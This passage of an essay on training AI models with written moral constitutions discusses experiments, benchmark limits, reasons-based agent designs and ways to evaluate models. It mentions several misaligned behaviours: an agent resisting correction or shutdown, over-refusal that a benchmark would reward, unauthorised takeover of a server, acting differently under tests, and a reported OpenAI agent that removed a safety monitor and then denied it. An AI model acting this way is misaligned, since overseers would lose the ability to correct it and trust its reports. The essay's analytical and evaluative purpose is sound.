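That advice is sensible, but the table shows more strongly that the choice of examples made more difference in this experiment than the choice among three major moral theories. Within each column, the top three constitutions are less than 5 points apart, while switching any of them from broad training to training on harassment alone adds more than 10. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the statistical tests treat five answers to one request as if they were separate trials, so repeating the training might reorder the top three. The subordinate model's last place is more convincing because it came last overall in all three columns.

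The researchers also asked the models about 360 statements of belief, to test whether each had adopted its own theory or just a general habit of being good. Broad consequentialist training raised agreement with utilitarian views from 61% to 82%. Broad Kantian training left agreement with duty-based views at 63% but cut agreement with utilitarian ones to 16%. The two narrow Kantian models agreed with duty-based views 96% and 94% of the time. The virtue constitution had little room to raise agreement, because the original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements. Most of the theories therefore recognisably changed the beliefs the models expressed, even when a model had learned its theory only from refusals to help with harassment.

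The subordinate constitution again did worst. After broad training, the model's agreement with statements about deferring to authority fell from 57% to 33%. It openly disagreed with only 5% of them, so it hadn't become rebellious. It mostly hedged, and it did so on every subject. The version trained on harassment hedged less, but it agreed both that it should maximise happiness and that it had duties to uphold whatever the consequences.

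Del Pinal and colleagues do not establish why this constitution made the model less safe. A plausible reason is that the constitution's first article requires the model to accept the user's guidance, while every safety example requires it to refuse the user. That would fit the earlier finding by Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn that subordinate models were the easiest to misuse.

### What refusals leave out

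That earlier study also found that the subordinate models showed the fewest existentially risky behaviours, so the same constitution can rank last on one measure of safety and first on another. HarmBench measures whether a model helps a person do harm. Its tests include no off switch, no resources to seize, and no long task that the model might protect from interruption, and the model loses nothing by refusing.

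The virtue constitution produced the safest model under broad training, but it also instructs the model to judge every instruction instead of obeying it. It makes the model's own flourishing its ultimate good, with helping people as the "arena" in which it flourishes, and instructs the model not to will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation. These articles produce firm refusals in a small chatbot, but a powerful agent that took them seriously might resist correction by its engineers just as firmly.

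The belief statements have a similar limit. A model that agrees that people have inviolable dignity has learned what a Kantian would say, but it hasn't applied the universal law test to a plan of its own or been asked to give anything up for the principle. We can't tell from the experiment which theory would be safest in a capable agent, although it does show that the theory in a written document can affect more of a model's behaviour than the training examples cover.

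The benchmark also has no harmless requests that a nervous model might turn down. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Teaching a model the reasons

A model that learns only which answers to give may have no basis for its answers in a new situation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested a remedy by training older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell almost to zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own, although they had been trained only to advise others. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

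They also tried training the model on cases that resembled the test. Its scores on that test improved, but its results in separate audits of its behaviour did not. A good score in a company's safety figures may therefore show only that the developers trained on something similar to the test.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues, including Kutasov, deals with an earlier stage of training. Midtraining comes after a model has learned to predict large amounts of general text and before developers train it on examples of good answers. Li and colleagues use it to teach the model about the document that describes its intended behaviour, so that the model generalises better from the later examples. The idea is attractive because an example of a refusal fits many rules, and a model that already knows the intended rule has a better chance of learning the right one from the example.

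These results don't solve the problem. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of Kutasov and colleagues, because they found that some kinds of training generalise much further than others. But Lindsey's account suggests that developers should expect training to generalise poorly unless tests show otherwise.

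### Keeping reasons apart from the score

Even a model that has learned good reasons stores them in its weights, where nobody can read them. Some researchers would rather give an agent an explicit record of the reasons for and against an action. Federico Faroldi proposes agents of this general kind in *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2025), and another design, GRACE (2026), separates an agent's moral reasoning from the rest of its decision-making.

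The research agent shows what difference this makes. Suppose that taking over a stranger's server would save time, which is worth 10 points, and that the owner's lack of consent costs 8. A single score records only the total, +2, and the agent goes ahead. An agent that represents reasons separately might store three items:

1. The server would save time. This counts in favour of using it.
2. The owner has not consented. This counts against using it.
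3. The second reason takes priority over the first.

The agent now leaves the server alone, no matter how much time it could save by acting. If the owner gives permission, the second reason no longer applies and the agent may go ahead. In a score, by contrast, permission and a sufficiently urgent deadline can have the same effect, since both raise the total. With explicit reasons, people can also see what to correct when the agent makes a mistake. They can add a missing reason or change a priority without guessing how a new weight will affect many other decisions.

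GRACE divides the work among three parts. A moral module uses explicit reasons to determine which kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can contain almost any existing agent, looks for the most effective way to act within those limits. A guard then checks that the agent stays within them. A language model could therefore do the planning without making the final decision about what is allowed.

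The reasons can come from any of the theories discussed so far. A failed universal law test could count as a reason against a plan, and so could a prediction that the people affected would never agree to it. But somebody has to choose and rank the reasons, and something has to detect when they apply. If the system describes the takeover as "balancing a workload", the reason about consent isn't triggered and the guard doesn't enforce it. The system can therefore still describe an action incorrectly, but people can at least see which description it used.

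### Checks for someone judging the work

Outsiders can begin by comparing a model's behavior with the document that describes how it should behave. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, told Lawfare that this is one purpose of publishing it. When a model does something bad, people can see whether its developers intended it or the training failed. Both companies admit to failures. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

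To assess a claim that training has made a model safe, it helps to ask whether the test resembled the training examples, whether the researchers ran the training more than once, whether the model still helps with harmless requests, and whether it behaves the same way when someone describes the same situation differently. An outsider can check the last two without access to the model's weights.

Another check is whether a model can defend its moral reasoning. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 dilemmas that have no agreed answer. A judge model identified the type of argument in each response, such as an appeal to consequences, an analogy or an established rule, and then asked the questions that arguments of that type invite. For an appeal to an established rule, one such question is whether the rule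 applies to the case. Two judge models scored the replies on whether the claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

The models defended themselves well, usually scoring far above the minimum. When they failed, it was mostly because their claims did not sufficiently support the conclusion. But Henselmans and colleagues scored the reasoning before each answer separately from the justification given to the reader. For every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least 20% of the dilemmas. The models also defended the earlier reasoning better than the justification. So even a convincing explanation may not give the considerations that led to the model's answer.

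The method has several limits. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, and Claude and Gemini provided only summaries of theirs. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested. A more fundamental limit is that the scores measure the quality of the defence, so a Kantian and a utilitarian can both score highly for opposite verdicts. A machine that cared only about digits of pi might also score highly if it learned to argue well about ethics.

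For that reason, someone judging an agent needs records of what it has done as well as what it says. The tests should give it tools, a task it could finish faster by breaking a rule, and people who try to interrupt it. Only some of the tests should look like simulations. The new Model Spec requires GPT to treat its side effects as real even when a task appears to be a test, so behaving differently in the tests that look simulated would be a clear failure. Constantin also mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it, so asking that agent about its conduct would have produced the wrong answer.
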